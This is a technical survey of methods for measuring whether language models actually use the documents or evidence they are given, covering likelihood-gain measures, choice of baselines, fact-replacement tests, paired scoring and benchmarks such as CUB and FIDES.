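The two terms could come from different models, one built to use context and one built without it. Fernandes and colleagues advise against this, because the difference might then come from the architecture, the training or the random seed. They trained a single model on inputs with varying amounts of context, so that it could translate with or without earlier sentences, and used it for both terms. (A related quantity, pointwise V-information, instead trains a separate model for inputs without evidence.)

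To check that CXMI tracks the use of context, the researchers used test sets that pair a correct translation with an incorrect one. For each sentence, they recorded whether the model preferred the correct translation with context and the incorrect one without it. The correlation between this yes-or-no result and the sentence's likelihood gain from context was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. These correlations are modest, and squaring them shows that the two measures share only 4% to 13% of their variance. We should expect some disagreement, since a rise in probability from 0.55 to 0.95 is a large gain but doesn't change which translation the model prefers. Even so, a developer can't treat a likelihood gain as a substitute for checking whether answers change.

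The models used less context than their design allowed. In those trained without extra data, most of the gain came from the first sentence of context. Further sentences added little, and those in the source language sometimes reduced the gain.

Fernandes and colleagues then tried to raise CXMI by changing the training. They randomly replaced words in the current source sentence with a placeholder and left the context intact, which made the context more useful for translation. CXMI rose consistently as they hid more words during training, even though they hid none at test time. Accuracy on German pronouns also improved in models trained from scratch, from 61.1% to 66.0% in the best case, but hardly changed in models with extensive pretraining.

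The clearest case was a model that read its context through a separate encoder. Without word dropout, it chose the right German pronoun 42.9% of the time, about the same as a model with no context (43.0%). With dropout, it reached 47.6%. The model had been able to read the context all along but had apparently learned to ignore it. This agrees with the supervised experiments on redundancy, because hiding words turns some redundant examples into context-critical ones.

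### Measures with similar names

Several other measures use the same formula or nearly the same name, and some of them can't detect neglect.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies the likelihood gain to single sentences and words under the name P-CXMI. For a word, both terms condition on the earlier words of the translation. The words with the highest values included pronouns, polite forms of address and verb forms that depend on earlier sentences. The measure works for any model that generates text from an input.

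In *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) use the gain to judge whether a chatbot's reply is faithful to a document. They subtract the reply's log-probability given only the conversation from its log-probability given the conversation and the document. On a benchmark of 11,059 human-labeled replies, the score identified faithful replies with an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.697, against 0.610 for the best earlier metric they tested. They computed the score with a small separate model, not with the chatbots that wrote the replies. A high score therefore shows only that the document makes the reply more likely under the separate model, and the chatbot may still have written the reply from memory.

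"Conditional PMI" can also refer to the text-generation method in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022). The summarizer normally picks words by their probability given the article. When the model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-word distribution, the method also subtracts a multiple of the word's log-probability without the article, which penalizes words that are merely common. "Conditional" refers to this uncertainty requirement. Applying the correction at every word lowered a standard measure of summary quality by 3.13%, while applying it only at uncertain words lowered it by 0.977%. The method changes what the model writes, so its output can't be used to measure how much the unmodified model relies on the article.

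*Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the retrieved documents raise the probability of the question, $\log p(q \mid e) - \log p(q)$, instead of the answer. This makes the score useful before anyone knows the right answer. With 20 documents, Llama-3-8B answered 52.1% of questions correctly when the documents were in the order that maximized the score and 46.9% when they were in the order that minimized it. However, a document can make a question very predictable even if the model then answers from memory, so the score doesn't directly measure whether the model neglects its evidence.

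The scores of Du and colleagues cover every possible answer. Their persuasion score for a piece of evidence is

$$\psi(e, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid q, e)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid q, e)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

The persuasion score is the average likelihood gain, with each answer weighted by its probability after the model sees the evidence. Averaging this score over many possible contexts gives the question's susceptibility score. If $p(a \mid q)$ is the model's answer distribution averaged over those contexts, susceptibility equals the mutual information between context and answer. It ranges from zero, when no context changes the answer distribution, to the entropy of the answers, when the context fully determines the answer.

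Neither score can be negative, so they measure how much the evidence changed the answers but not in which direction. If a document moves 0.3 of the probability from one wrong answer to another, the right answer's gain is zero, but the persuasion score is positive. The scores are useful for finding questions on which evidence has little effect of any kind.

These scores are also hard to compute exactly, because a model can produce endlessly many answers. Du and colleagues approximated them with the distribution of the next token, which works poorly if competing answers begin with the same token, as 1879 and 1889 may. To check the scores, they tested whether persuasion scores were higher for contexts whose answer the model adopted than for contexts where it kept its original answer. They were higher by a statistically significant margin for 59% of 122 topics with open-ended questions, but for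 only 34% with yes-or-no questions.

### Which answer to score

Developers usually score the gold answer, which is the one the test set lists as correct. The gain in its likelihood shows whether the evidence helps the model towards the right answer. If several wordings are acceptable, the developer should score all of them, because a document can shift probability between "New York" and "New York City" without adding information. *IG-Search* (2026), a training method that rewards agents for searches that raise the gold answer's likelihood, averages the log-probabilities of the accepted variants.

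Scoring the model's own answer comes closer to the user's concern, which is whether this particular reply depended on the document. The developer generates an answer with the evidence present, then scores the same answer again with the evidence removed. This method is biased because the model picked the answer while it had the evidence, so the answer tends to be one that the evidence made more likely. If the developer samples answers this way, their expected gain is the sum in the persuasion score, with $p(a \mid q)$ taken from the run with only the question. That sum can't be negative, even when the evidence is noise, so a small positive average is weak evidence that the model uses its documents well.

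The developer can compare the gold answer with a rival, such as the answer that a doctored document supports. To do this, the developer computes $\log p(\text{gold}) - \log p(\text{rival})$ with each version of the evidence and measures how much the difference changes. This shows whether the evidence shifts the model's preference between the two answers, and it excludes anything that raises or lowers both log-probabilities equally.

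### Adding up the tokens

Summing the gain over an answer's tokens gives the gain for the whole answer. Averaging gives the gain per token, which is easier to compare between short and long answers. The choice matters most when a single word carries the information. Suppose a document reports that a clinic has moved to Leicester, and the model splits the name into "Lei" and "cester". Without the document, the model gives "Lei" a probability of 0.01 and then "cester" 0.95. With the document, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.99. The gains are 4.50 and 0.04 nats, or 4.54 in total. If the target is a 20-token sentence that includes the name and the other tokens gain nothing, the total is still 4.54, but the average falls to 0.23.

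Papers differ on whether to sum or average scores over an answer's tokens. *SCORE* (2026), a set of measures for judging model answers, averages them to avoid length bias. Liu, Jain and colleagues define their gain as a sum but average over tokens when they compare contexts. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) uses the sum but compares results only within a model, because some of the models it tests split a four-digit number into five tokens and others into three. A model and its fine-tuned version normally split text the same way, so a developer can use either method to compare them. The sum suits short factual answers. For long answers, it is better to score the deciding words separately.

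The Leicester example also shows how earlier tokens carry information from the evidence. "Cester" gains almost nothing because the model has already received "Lei", which in practice only the document could have supplied. The sum is unaffected because it includes the gain at "Lei", but the effect misleads a developer who looks at later tokens alone or scores a sentence that repeats a name from the previous sentence. Van der Poel and colleagues found a related pattern in a summarizer based on BART. Their correction lowered the score of the first token in an unsupported phrase by 0.13 on average, and the scores of later tokens by 0.07.

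The problem is worse for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning quotes the document and the developer scores the final answer after that reasoning, the evidence stays in the input when the document is removed. The gain will be close to zero even if the model relied on the document completely. The developer should either score the answer straight after the question or have the model write new reasoning in each condition. New reasoning varies from run to run, so with the second method the developer must average over several runs.

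### When the probabilities are not available

As Liu, Qi and colleagues note, most leading closed models don't give direct access to token likelihoods. The simplest alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers correctly in 90 of 100 attempts with the document and 60 of 100 without it, the estimated gain is 0.405 nats, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.17. Counting works badly for rare answers, because an answer that never appears in 100 attempts might have a probability of 0.02 or of one in a million, and the gain would be very different.

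Another option is to score the closed model's answers with an open model. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) does this to find sentences that the retrieved text doesn't support. It measures how much each sentence's average log-probability rises when the scorer sees the full context instead of none. With a 14-billion-parameter scorer, this gain ranked a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a supported one 74.5% of the time on the main benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. On a benchmark of short factual answers, the figure was only 60.3%. Bouke attributes this to the scorer often being able to produce such answers from memory, so that even a well-supported answer stays almost as likely when the passage is removed.

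This is a reasonable way to pick sentences for a person to check, but it is weak evidence about neglect because the gain measures how a passage affects the scorer's predictions, not the closed model's. The closed model may have had more or less background information than the scorer, and it may have ignored a passage that the scorer used.

### What to put in place of the evidence

Computing $\log p(a \mid q)$ requires an input without the evidence. There are several ways to make one, and they can give quite different results.

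Leaving the evidence out is the simplest choice, and it matches the definition. It also shortens the input, removes any headings or instructions that came with the document, and may give the model a kind of input it never saw in training.

Replacing the correct document with an unrelated one keeps the length and layout similar, but the unrelated document can itself lower the model's score. Liu, Jain and colleagues tested six models on trivia questions with the correct document, with no document, and with a document taken from a different question. All six did worse with the unrelated document than with none. Llama-3-8B scored 88.8% with the correct document, 70.8% with none and 57.9% with an unrelated one. The correct document therefore seems to add 18 percentage points compared with no document, but 31 compared with an unrelated one. The choice of baseline made little difference for Gemma-2-9B,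 which scored only about two points lower with an unrelated document than with none.

A document on the same topic can have the opposite effect. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, wrote 150 multiple-choice questions on Bangladeshi law. They supplied each question with the section of law that decides it and four other sections of the same act. In one comparison they removed all the law. In another they replaced only the deciding section with a further section of the same act. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in all four orderings of the options. For the models before fine-tuning, supplying the deciding section changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

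| Model | Compared with no law | Compared with the deciding section replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.3 | 14.7 |

For the smallest Qwen model, more than half of the apparent benefit remained when the deciding section was missing. The other sections may have narrowed the options or reminded the model of the relevant area of law. The right-hand column is therefore a better measure of whether the model reads the deciding fact.

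The choice of substitute for the evidence can also change the conclusion about fine-tuning. Mahadi and colleagues tested models on bar-examination questions in Bangla, giving them sections of law retrieved by search software. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B increased the benefit of these sections by 8.1 points relative to providing no law. Relative to providing irrelevant legal text of the same length, the increase was 2.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

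*Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) accounts for topic in another way. It adapts van der Poel and colleagues' method by keeping three keywords from the article in the version that otherwise omits it, so the subtraction removes what the topic alone would make likely. A developer measuring a gain can do the same by including the document's title or subject, but none of its contents, in the version without the document.

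An unrelated document substituted for the evidence should not contain a competing answer, because that would make the evidence look much more valuable than it is. Liu hid a statement like "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long input and asked for the code. When the surrounding text was of the same kind but gave no other code for the river, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 0.03 nats on the right answer in inputs of 2,048 tokens. One statement giving the river a different code raised the loss to 1.37 nats.

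### Blank text and masked attention

Blank text of equal length is not a reliable neutral substitute for the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted 30,000 tokens of white space between the material a model needed and the question. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, fell by 1.0 points for GPT-4o, 3.9 for Gemini and 67.6 for Claude 3.5. These models are now old, and few evidence inputs are that long, but the results show that models can react very differently to blank space. Liu found that 4,096 tokens of white space cut the small Qwen model's MMLU accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral text of the same length left it at 57.5%. White space did no such damage at 2,048 tokens.

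Masking leaves the document in place but prevents the model from reading it. The developer blocks attention to the document from every later token, since even one unblocked token could carry its information forward. The hidden tokens keep their position numbers, so the question's position doesn't change. Du, Tian and colleagues found that performance dropped even when they masked the extra text, and concluded that length alone lowers performance.

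Liu's experiments are evidence against using masking to control for length. At 32,000 tokens, the median loss on the right answer was 0.004 nats when neutral text of random numbers was visible, and 1.20 nats when the same text was masked. Masking leaves a long gap in the positions, which the model never encounters in training. If a developer masked evidence of that length, the gap could artificially lower $\log p(a \mid q)$ and inflate the gain by more than a nat. The effect depends on the model (on a smaller Qwen model, masking raised the loss by only 0.1 to 0.4 nats), and Liu measured it on one artificial task with small models. It is probably minor for a short passage, but the developer can check by masking irrelevant text of the same length.

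### Deleting only the deciding sentence

The smallest change is to remove only the sentence that supplies the answer, which keeps the topic, layout and most of the length the same. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses puzzles from linguistics olympiads, in which a solver works out the rules of a language from a few translated examples. The examples contain everything needed, so removing one can make particular questions unanswerable without changing the rest of the puzzle. The researchers classify each puzzle as fragile or robust to such deletions before they test any model.

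An ordinary document may state a fact twice. Deleting either sentence then has little effect, so the model appears not to need the fact. Bouke reports this problem when removing one chunk of context at a time. A sentence supported by several chunks can show only a small drop in likelihood for each removal. Removing single chunks was also slightly worse at identifying unsupported sentences than removing the whole context. The developer should delete every statement of the fact and have a person confirm that nobody could work out the answer from what remains. Deleting an irrelevant sentence of similar length, as a control, shows how much of the drop comes simply from changing the text.

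For most document-based models, the best starting point is to replace the document with an unrelated one of similar length that contains no answer to the question, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. The developer should also run the model with no document. If the original document raises the answer's likelihood by a similar amount in both comparisons, the choice of substitute probably isn't what produces the result. If the two gains differ widely, the other substitutes help to find out why.

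### Other distortions and how to catch them

Even a good substitute can change more than the information available to the model, and it often affects the format of the answer. Mahadi and colleagues' fine-tuning taught the models to reply with a fixed line such as "FINAL ANSWER: (B)". On the same 398 items, one fine-tuned Qwen model's measured improvement was 50 percentage points when a program accepted only this format, and 3 points when the researchers supplied the beginning of the line and compared the probabilities of the four letters.

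The format of the reply can distort a likelihood gain in the same way. A model might reply "I think it's Leicester" when given only the question, but just "Leicester" when also given a document. Scoring "Leicester" as the first word of the reply in both conditions makes the document look more useful than it was. The developer can prevent this by starting the reply with the same words in both conditions and scoring only what follows.

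It is harder to notice when an input is unfamiliar to the model. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) describes a translation model trained only on single sentences, which did much worse when given whole documents. The reverse can happen to a model whose fine-tuning examples always included a document. $p(a \mid q)$ may then be low because the model is not used to seeing a question alone, rather than because it doesn't know the answer. A useful control is a set of questions that the document can't help with, such as simple arithmetic. If their answers also become less likely when the document is removed, the change of input is affecting the model regardless of what the document says.

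The same study shows why a test needs the correct evidence as well as a substitute. One translation model with high overall quality scores did equally well with correct and random context, and its CXMI was low or negative. The researchers concluded that it wasn't using the correct context. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) found that random context barely harmed some newer translation models, and suggested that this robustness may also come from poor use of context. But an ideal model would also ignore random context while benefiting from the correct context, so a test needs to compare the model's results with each.

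Training a model to refuse can produce a large gain even if the model doesn't use the document's facts. Developers sometimes train a model to decline when no document supports an answer. Suppose that without a document, such a model declines with probability 0.90, gives the right answer with probability 0.08 and gives a wrong one with probability 0.02. With a document, it stops declining, and the two answers' probabilities rise to 0.80 and 0.20. The right answer gains $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. But the right answer is four times as likely as the wrong one in both conditions, so the document only stopped the model from declining. Comparing the right answer's gain with the wrong answer's reveals this. Testing with an unrelated document also reveals it, if the presence of any document is enough to stop the refusals. It also helps to score the refusal, which shows how much probability moved from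 declining to answering.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer from company documents and then tests it on a question whose answer the starting model partly knew. The probabilities of the correct answer are:

| Model | With the document | Without the document | Likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.405 nats |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.054 nats |

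The gain was $\log(0.90/0.60)$ before fine-tuning and $\log(0.95/0.90)$ after. Fine-tuning reduced it by 0.351 nats, or 87%. This reduction alone does not show that the model has learned to ignore its documents.

The table doesn't yet show that fine-tuning taught the model to ignore the document. The answer became more likely both with and without the document, and the gain from the document fell because the improvement was much larger without it. The fine-tuned model may have learned the fact. Once it assigns the answer a probability of 0.90 without the document, even perfect use of the document could add at most 0.105 nats to the answer's log-likelihood.

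The size of the fall also depends on the scale. Odds are the probability of the answer divided by the probability of everything else. The document raised the odds from 1.5 to 9 in the starting model, a factor of 6, and from 9 to 19 in the fine-tuned model, a factor of about 2.1. In natural logarithms of the odds, the document's effect fell from 1.79 to 0.75, or by 58%. The effect falls on both scales, but neither scale separates how much of the fall came from the model using the document less and how much came from it having already learned the answer.

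The 0.60 also needs checking, because fine-tuning could raise the closed-book probability without teaching the model anything about the company. This would happen if the starting model sometimes declined to answer without a document and fine-tuning removed that habit. The probabilities also come from a single question. If the developer had estimated them from 100 attempts in each condition, the fine-tuned model's gain of 0.054 would have a margin of error of about 0.08, making it indistinguishable from zero.

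The document and the model's memory give the same answer here, so a model that uses the document and one that ignores it could produce the same second row. Distinguishing them requires a document that gives a different answer.

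## Telling neglect from knowledge the model already has

To tell whether a model ignores a document or already knows what it says, a developer can change the fact in the document that decides the answer and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

Suppose a company document says that the support office is in Leeds. Two fine-tuned models both give "Leeds" a probability of 0.95 with the document and 0.90 without it, so each has a likelihood gain of 0.054 nats. The developer then changes "Leeds" to "Bristol" throughout the document and asks the same question:

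| | "Bristol", no document | "Bristol", edited document | "Leeds", edited document | Any other answer, edited document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Model A uses the document, and its gain on "Leeds" was small only because it already gave that answer a high probability without the document. If Model B always prints its most probable answer, it prints "Leeds" whichever city the document names, which is evidence neglect. The document still raises Model B's probability of "Bristol" fivefold, a gain of 1.61 nats (compared with 3.56 for Model A), but this is too little to change the answer.

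The edit separates the models because it turns a question that both could answer from memory into a context-critical one. The evidence could add little to the log-probability of "Leeds", which was already close to certain, but it could add up to 3.91 nats to that of "Bristol", which starts at a probability of 0.02.

Studying the original run, however closely, could not have distinguished neglect from prior knowledge. Zhang and Li (2026) prove this for AI agents that analyse data in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*. For any run on the original evidence, they construct two agents that take the same steps and give the same answer, but respond differently once the evidence changes. Any score computed from the original run is therefore the same for both agents, even if it takes every step of the written reasoning into account.

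### Running the replacement test

The replacement test has four steps.

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly closed-book. One correct answer may be luck, so ask each question in several wordings.
2. Change the one fact that decides the answer, everywhere the document states or implies it. Leave the question and the rest of the document alone.
3. Have the model answer from the original document and, in a separate run, from the edited one.
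4. Count how often the edited document produces the old answer, the new answer, and anything else.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) counted a fact as known only if the model gave the same answer to every wording of the question and also rejected the alternative. A single yes-or-no question would have been less reliable, because models tend to agree with the claim in the question.

The second step takes a lot of care. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited scientific papers by changing a name, a number, a comparison, a yes-or-no answer, or the direction of a result, and then updated every passage that depended on the change. Validators checked that the edited paper supported the new answer and that no remaining text supported the old one. People reviewed every test pair before any model received it.

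Xu and colleagues started from questions that the model answered correctly when given the original paper, rather than closed-book. Before further training, Qwen3-4B kept the old answer on 20.1% of these. They also measured its closed-book preference for that answer separately, and their figures imply that the rate was about 12% where the preference was weakest and 29% where it was strongest. A test restricted to well-known facts will therefore find more neglect than users would meet on an ordinary mix of questions, so reporting results by how strongly the model preferred the old answer is useful.

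### Counting the other answers

Developers often reduce the results to one ratio. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) reports the share of replies that match the document, the share that match the model's memory, and a "memorization ratio", which is the second share divided by the sum of both. This ratio excludes replies that match neither. On ConFiQA, a benchmark of altered passages, 43.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies matched the document and 15.4% matched memory, so at least 40.8% matched neither. Its memorization ratio was 26.1%, which could be misread as meaning that the model follows the document about three-quarters of the time.

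On altered Natural Questions passages, the same model's two shares were 73.4% and 32.4%. They add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have matched both answers, as "Leeds, although the document says Bristol" would. Such a reply shows that the model read the document, so a tester should not count it as neglect.

The other replies can include refusals, warnings about the document and plain mistakes. Multiple-choice questions hide these differences. Zhang and Li gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology and removed the evidence for the right answer from the data files. The Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still chose the original answer. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but chose it as the only option left. When the researchers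 added an option for insufficient data, credit for the original answer fell by more than half, and accuracy on the intact data did not change.

A language model is a risky scorer because, like the model under test, it can let what it already knows override the text it is given. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which an altered passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment was possible, and the reference answer was "yes". The tested model agreed and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between humans. For short answers, a program that checks the reply against a list of accepted wordings avoids this problem.

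The scorer also needs the answer that fits the changed data. Zhang and Li gave language-model judges the original answer key, as a benchmark would, and showed them runs on reversed data. Runs that followed the reversed data outscored runs that didn't in only about 12% of comparisons.

### Scoring in pairs

Averaging over original and edited documents can flatter a model that never reads. If it knows every original answer, it gets all the originals right and all the edits wrong, for an average of 50%. Paired scoring gives credit only when both answers are correct:

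$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(q_i, e_i) = a_i]\;\mathbf{1}[f(q_i, e_i') = a_i']$$

Here $f(q, e)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ with evidence $e$, and each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The original evidence $e_i$ supports $a_i$, and the edited evidence $e_i'$ supports a different answer $a_i'$. If the model is deterministic and ignores the evidence, it gives the same answer both times. That answer can't equal both $a_i$ and $a_i'$, so the product is zero for every question and $P$ is zero.

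The guarantee weakens if the model samples its answers. Suppose it ignores the evidence and gives the old answer with probability $p$ and the new one with probability $p'$. Two independent samples are both correct with probability $pp'$, which has a maximum of 25% because $p + p'$ can't exceed 1. The simplest fix is to have the model always choose its most probable token. In the invented example, Model A then passes the pair and Model B fails. With sampling, they would pass 66.5% and 9.5% of the time.

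If a model passes a pair, its answer depends on the evidence, but the dependence may be crude. A model that copies any city it finds in the document would pass the Leeds and Bristol pair. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) tests for a related shortcut, in which the model reacts only to whether the evidence sounds favourable. Each pair keeps the evidence fixed and changes the question, so that the evidence bears on only one of the two questions. A model that takes the shortcut gives both questions the same label and fails.

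Testing more versions of each question catches more kinds of failure. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) keeps each question fixed while adding or removing evidence, inserting distractors or introducing contradictions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94.4% on a joint measure but answered 5% of the cases in which the evidence contradicted itself. That 5% is very few cases, because the test has only 40 sets of questions.

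Zhang and Li combine a removal test with a replacement test. In their "evidence-grounded accuracy", a correct answer counts only if the agent also changes or qualifies it when the evidence is removed, and switches it when the evidence is reversed. The Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy, 83% with no data, and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate of the three Claude models but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, at 56%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got every original question right and scored 31%. With 18 questions and so few models, the reversal in rank could be chance, but the gap between 95% and 41% is much less likely to be.

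### Faults in the edited documents

A model can fail the replacement test because the document was badly edited. The most common fault is an incomplete swap, which led Goyal and colleagues to write their own conflict sets. If the developer changes "Leeds" to "Bristol" but leaves a sentence about the office's Yorkshire postcode, the document supports both cities, and a model that answers "Leeds" may have read it closely. Even a passing mention can matter. Sun and colleagues cite a study of real documents in which models were more likely to keep their original answer if it appeared anywhere in the text.

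Traces of the original can also survive outside the text. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents found an old file name in a compressed file's header and worked out that the researchers had swapped two items. Some of their data files also contained precomputed summaries of the original data. They fixed this by passing every file, including the originals, through the same program before each test.

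Edits that are sound on their own can contradict each other when a model searches them in the same database. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) put 1,000 ConFiQA examples into one database and required that no two give different values for the same property of the same thing. At most 356 could use their altered versions at once. A developer who loaded all 1,000 altered versions would be testing how the model handles documents that disagree, which is a different problem.

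The original evidence needs checking too. Zhang and Li began with 22 questions that could be answered from the data, then dropped four because the unedited data did not support the benchmark's official answer.

A model may also reject contradictory evidence because it is implausible. Sun and colleagues took plausible contradictions from existing datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, and used a language model to rewrite passages into implausible ones. In one example, a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. The plausible contradiction attributed them to the gravity of Mars, and the implausible one to a dance party. A model that rejects the dance party explanation may be weighing the evidence sensibly. Swapping names at random can produce similar absurdities without the developer noticing, so the replacement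 should be of the same type as the original and believable in context.

### Controls

A paraphrase changes the wording but not the deciding fact, so the answer should stay the same. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen3-4B answered 49.0% of questions correctly from the original papers, 48.7% from paraphrases, and 44.5% from papers with a changed fact. Rewording evidently did little harm, so it can't explain most of the drop on papers with a changed fact. Xu and colleagues also inserted irrelevant text of matching length to check whether editing in general had an effect.

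Irrelevant edits also show how often an answer changes for no good reason. Zhang and Li shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers, none of which affects the right answer. The Claude agents kept their original answer in 98% of cases, the same rate as when they were rerun on unchanged data. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed the reversed evidence in only 61% of runs and kept their original answer in 30%.

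Questions about invented facts test whether the model can read the evidence at all. The model has no memory of an invented company, so a wrong answer about its office suggests that the model can't extract the fact or doesn't use documents in general. If the model reads invented facts well but fails on edited versions of familiar ones, it is more likely that its memory is competing with the document.

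Zhang and Li ran a strong version of this comparison. For ten questions about genes, they replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the question and the data. This left the measurements unchanged, but the agents could no longer recall anything about the genes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the reversed data, and their earlier failures to follow it were mostly because they recognized the genes. Removing the names also removes other helpful cues, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

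Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, which weakens the defense that the agents were distrusting data that contradict known biology, as a good scientist would. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, the agents followed it only slightly more often, 67% of the time.

### CUB and FIDES

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses replacement tests to compare seven techniques for changing how much a model uses its context, including fine-tuning, better prompts and changes to decoding (the procedure that picks each token). It tests 11 models, from GPT2-XL to GPT-4.1, on three datasets with about 11,700 test examples in total.

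Each example has a "gold" context, which is relevant and correct, a conflicting one, which contradicts the model's memory, or an irrelevant one, which doesn't help. With a gold or conflicting context, the model scores 1 if it gives the answer the context supports and 0 otherwise. With an irrelevant context, it scores 1 if it gives the same answer as it did with no context.

The three datasets differ in realism. CounterFact consists of single-sentence facts that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized. Its conflicts replace a true detail with a false one, such as changing Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to France. The second dataset uses Natural Questions passages with swapped answers, following the method of Longpre and colleagues. The third, DRUID, pairs real claims with evidence from the internet that people had labelled as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient.

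Prompting, fine-tuning and one method that suppresses "memory" attention heads brought every model to a nearly perfect score on conflicting CounterFact sentences, but brought no comparable improvement on the other two datasets. A developer who tested a repair only on short synthetic facts would have thought the problem was solved. Larger models also tended to do worse on CounterFact but better on the other two datasets. Hagström and colleagues suggest that one bare sentence isn't enough to override what a large model has firmly learned. If so, a low score on such sentences is weak evidence of how the model treats a full document.

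No technique did best on every kind of context. On Natural Questions, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74.2% on gold and conflicting contexts but 46.3% on irrelevant ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that checked its own answers for relevance and faithfulness averaged 59.1% on gold and conflicting contexts and 73.3% on irrelevant ones. Training a model to follow whatever context it receives can make it follow irrelevant text too.

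CUB's scoring has limits as a test for neglect. A model that answers a question from memory gets full marks when the context is gold, so only the conflicting contexts can reveal neglect. Even there, a model scores zero whether it gives the memorized answer or any other wrong answer. Every model had memorized at least 70% of the CounterFact facts, but the contexts for the remaining facts may not have conflicted with what some models knew.

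In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) select their questions more strictly. They took 8,000 examples each from altered versions of Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For PopQA and TriviaQA, they kept only questions on which models had strong prior knowledge. GPT-4 then rewrote the words that gave the answer in those two datasets, and people checked that the new answer was of the right type and the passage was believable. With standard decoding, four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the new answer between 58.5% and 78.1% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The remaining replies are not all neglect, because the measure requires an exact match and groups old answers with every other failure.

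FIDES itself is a decoding method that leaves the weights unchanged. At each token, it runs the model with and without the document and combines the two sets of scores:

$$z^{\text{final}} = (1 + \alpha)\, z^{\text{ctx}} - \alpha\, z^{\text{noctx}}$$

The scores $z$ are log-probabilities up to a constant, so this adds $\alpha$ times each token's likelihood gain to its log-probability with the document. FIDES sets $\alpha$ separately for each token based on how much the two runs differ. For one model, $\alpha$ averaged 0.84 on answer tokens and 0.25 on function words such as "the".

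With this method, the four models gave the new answer 81.7% to 92.5% of the time. The method only recombines probabilities that the models already produce, so in many cases where normal generation missed the new answer, the document must already have made it more likely. The same is true of Model B, where "Bristol" overtakes "Leeds" once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.3, if each city is a single token.

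Yu and colleagues include two controls that a tester could copy. One uses 8,000 unaltered Natural Questions examples to check that FIDES does no harm when the document and the model's memory agree. The other mixes irrelevant documents into the search results for PopQA. When half the documents were irrelevant, accuracy fell by 5.7 points with FIDES and 12.8 with normal generation. They also warn that FIDES will follow a wrong or malicious document.

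### How far a model should follow its document

Whether Model A's behaviour is better than Model B's depends on the task. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving models the same facts and conflicts in five kinds of task. In the first two, the model had to copy a sentence from the passage or answer only from the passage. In the third, it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. In the fourth, it had to report both the passage's answer and its own, and in the fifth, it had to explain a disagreement between two passages.

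Conflict between the passage and the model's beliefs made little difference when the model only had to copy, but it lowered performance in the other tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to rely on the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages that contradicted its beliefs than with passages that agreed with them. When it had to ignore the passage, accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. The model therefore made errors in both directions, sometimes using memory instead of the passage and sometimes the reverse. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

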